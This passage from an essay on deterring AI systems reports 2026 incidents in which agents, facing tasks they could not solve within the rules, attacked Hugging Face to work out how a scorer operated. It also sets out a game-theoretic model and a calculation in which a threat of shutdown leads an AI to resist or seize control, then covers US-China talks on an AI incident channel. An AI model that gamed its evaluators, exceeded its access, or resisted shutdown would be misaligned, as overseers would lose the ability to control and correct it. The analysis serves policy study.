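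The agents' own reasoning described the attack as out of scope, so understanding was not the main problem. It is less certain that a model will believe a threat. Testers often place models in invented situations, and a model that has seen many fictional threats has some reason to discount a real one. The July agents made the opposite mistake and took precautions against an automatic scorer that didn't exist.

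The fourth condition did not hold for many of the agents. In the earlier formula, (p − q) × L > G, a threat deters only if the penalty is more likely after disobeying (p) than after obeying (q). An agent whose task had no solution within the rules could expect to fail whether or not it obeyed, so p and q were about equal. The threat therefore gave it no reason to obey, but did give the agents a reason to attack Hugging Face and find out how the scorer worked.

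Salib and Goldstein have used game theory to argue that threatening to shut down an AI system can backfire in a similar way, by giving the system a reason to act first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes such a game, in which people choose between trusting the system and trying to shut it down, while the system chooses between cooperating and trying to seize control. The game has two stable outcomes. Either both sides hold back because each expects the other to, or both attack because neither wants to wait for an attack it expects.

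A simplified calculation shows how a threat could move the system from one outcome to the other. Suppose the system cares only about continuing its work. Let k be the chance that people leave it running if it cooperates, and c its chance of success if it resists. It will resist when c is greater than k. If c is 5%, it cooperates as long as k is above 5%. But if it learns that its developer will delete it tomorrow whatever it does, k falls to zero and it resists. The threat therefore has to come with a believable promise to leave the system running if it cooperates. It is hard to make that promise believable when companies routinely replace old models and models have learned that testers don't always tell them the truth.

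The game assumes that the system has a lasting goal of its own, but the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence of one. Developers can also retrain the system, which no state can do to another. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to respect limits, and this seems to have helped.

A developer that can still retrain a system or switch it off has less need to deter it. Once the system is running on computers that nobody can find, nobody can credibly threaten to switch it off. Deterrence by shutdown therefore can't replace the human check, because it works only while people still have that check. Physical barriers, unlike threats, don't depend on what the system values or believes. A computer without a network connection can confine any agent, provided it really has no connection.

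### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments have agreed to much less than MAIM would require. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The Lima statement on human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not AI research.

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry said it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but Beijing still uses the term "artificial intelligence". Officials had already discussed AI shortly before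 the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). That may be why some accounts call the November meeting the next round, while Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* calls it the first.

The announcement didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

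A channel like this could prevent a mistaken retaliation, although it involves no red line or threat. If AI agents from an American test disabled a Chinese hospital, Beijing might assume that the US government had attacked, and a prompt warning could correct that. But the warning would depend on the developer disclosing the incident, and Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Even then, a developer may notice an incident late, as OpenAI did in July. Chris McGuire, the former arms-control official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

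By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two countries had established the dialogue but were still setting up the channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report of his speech, does not mention any session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place.
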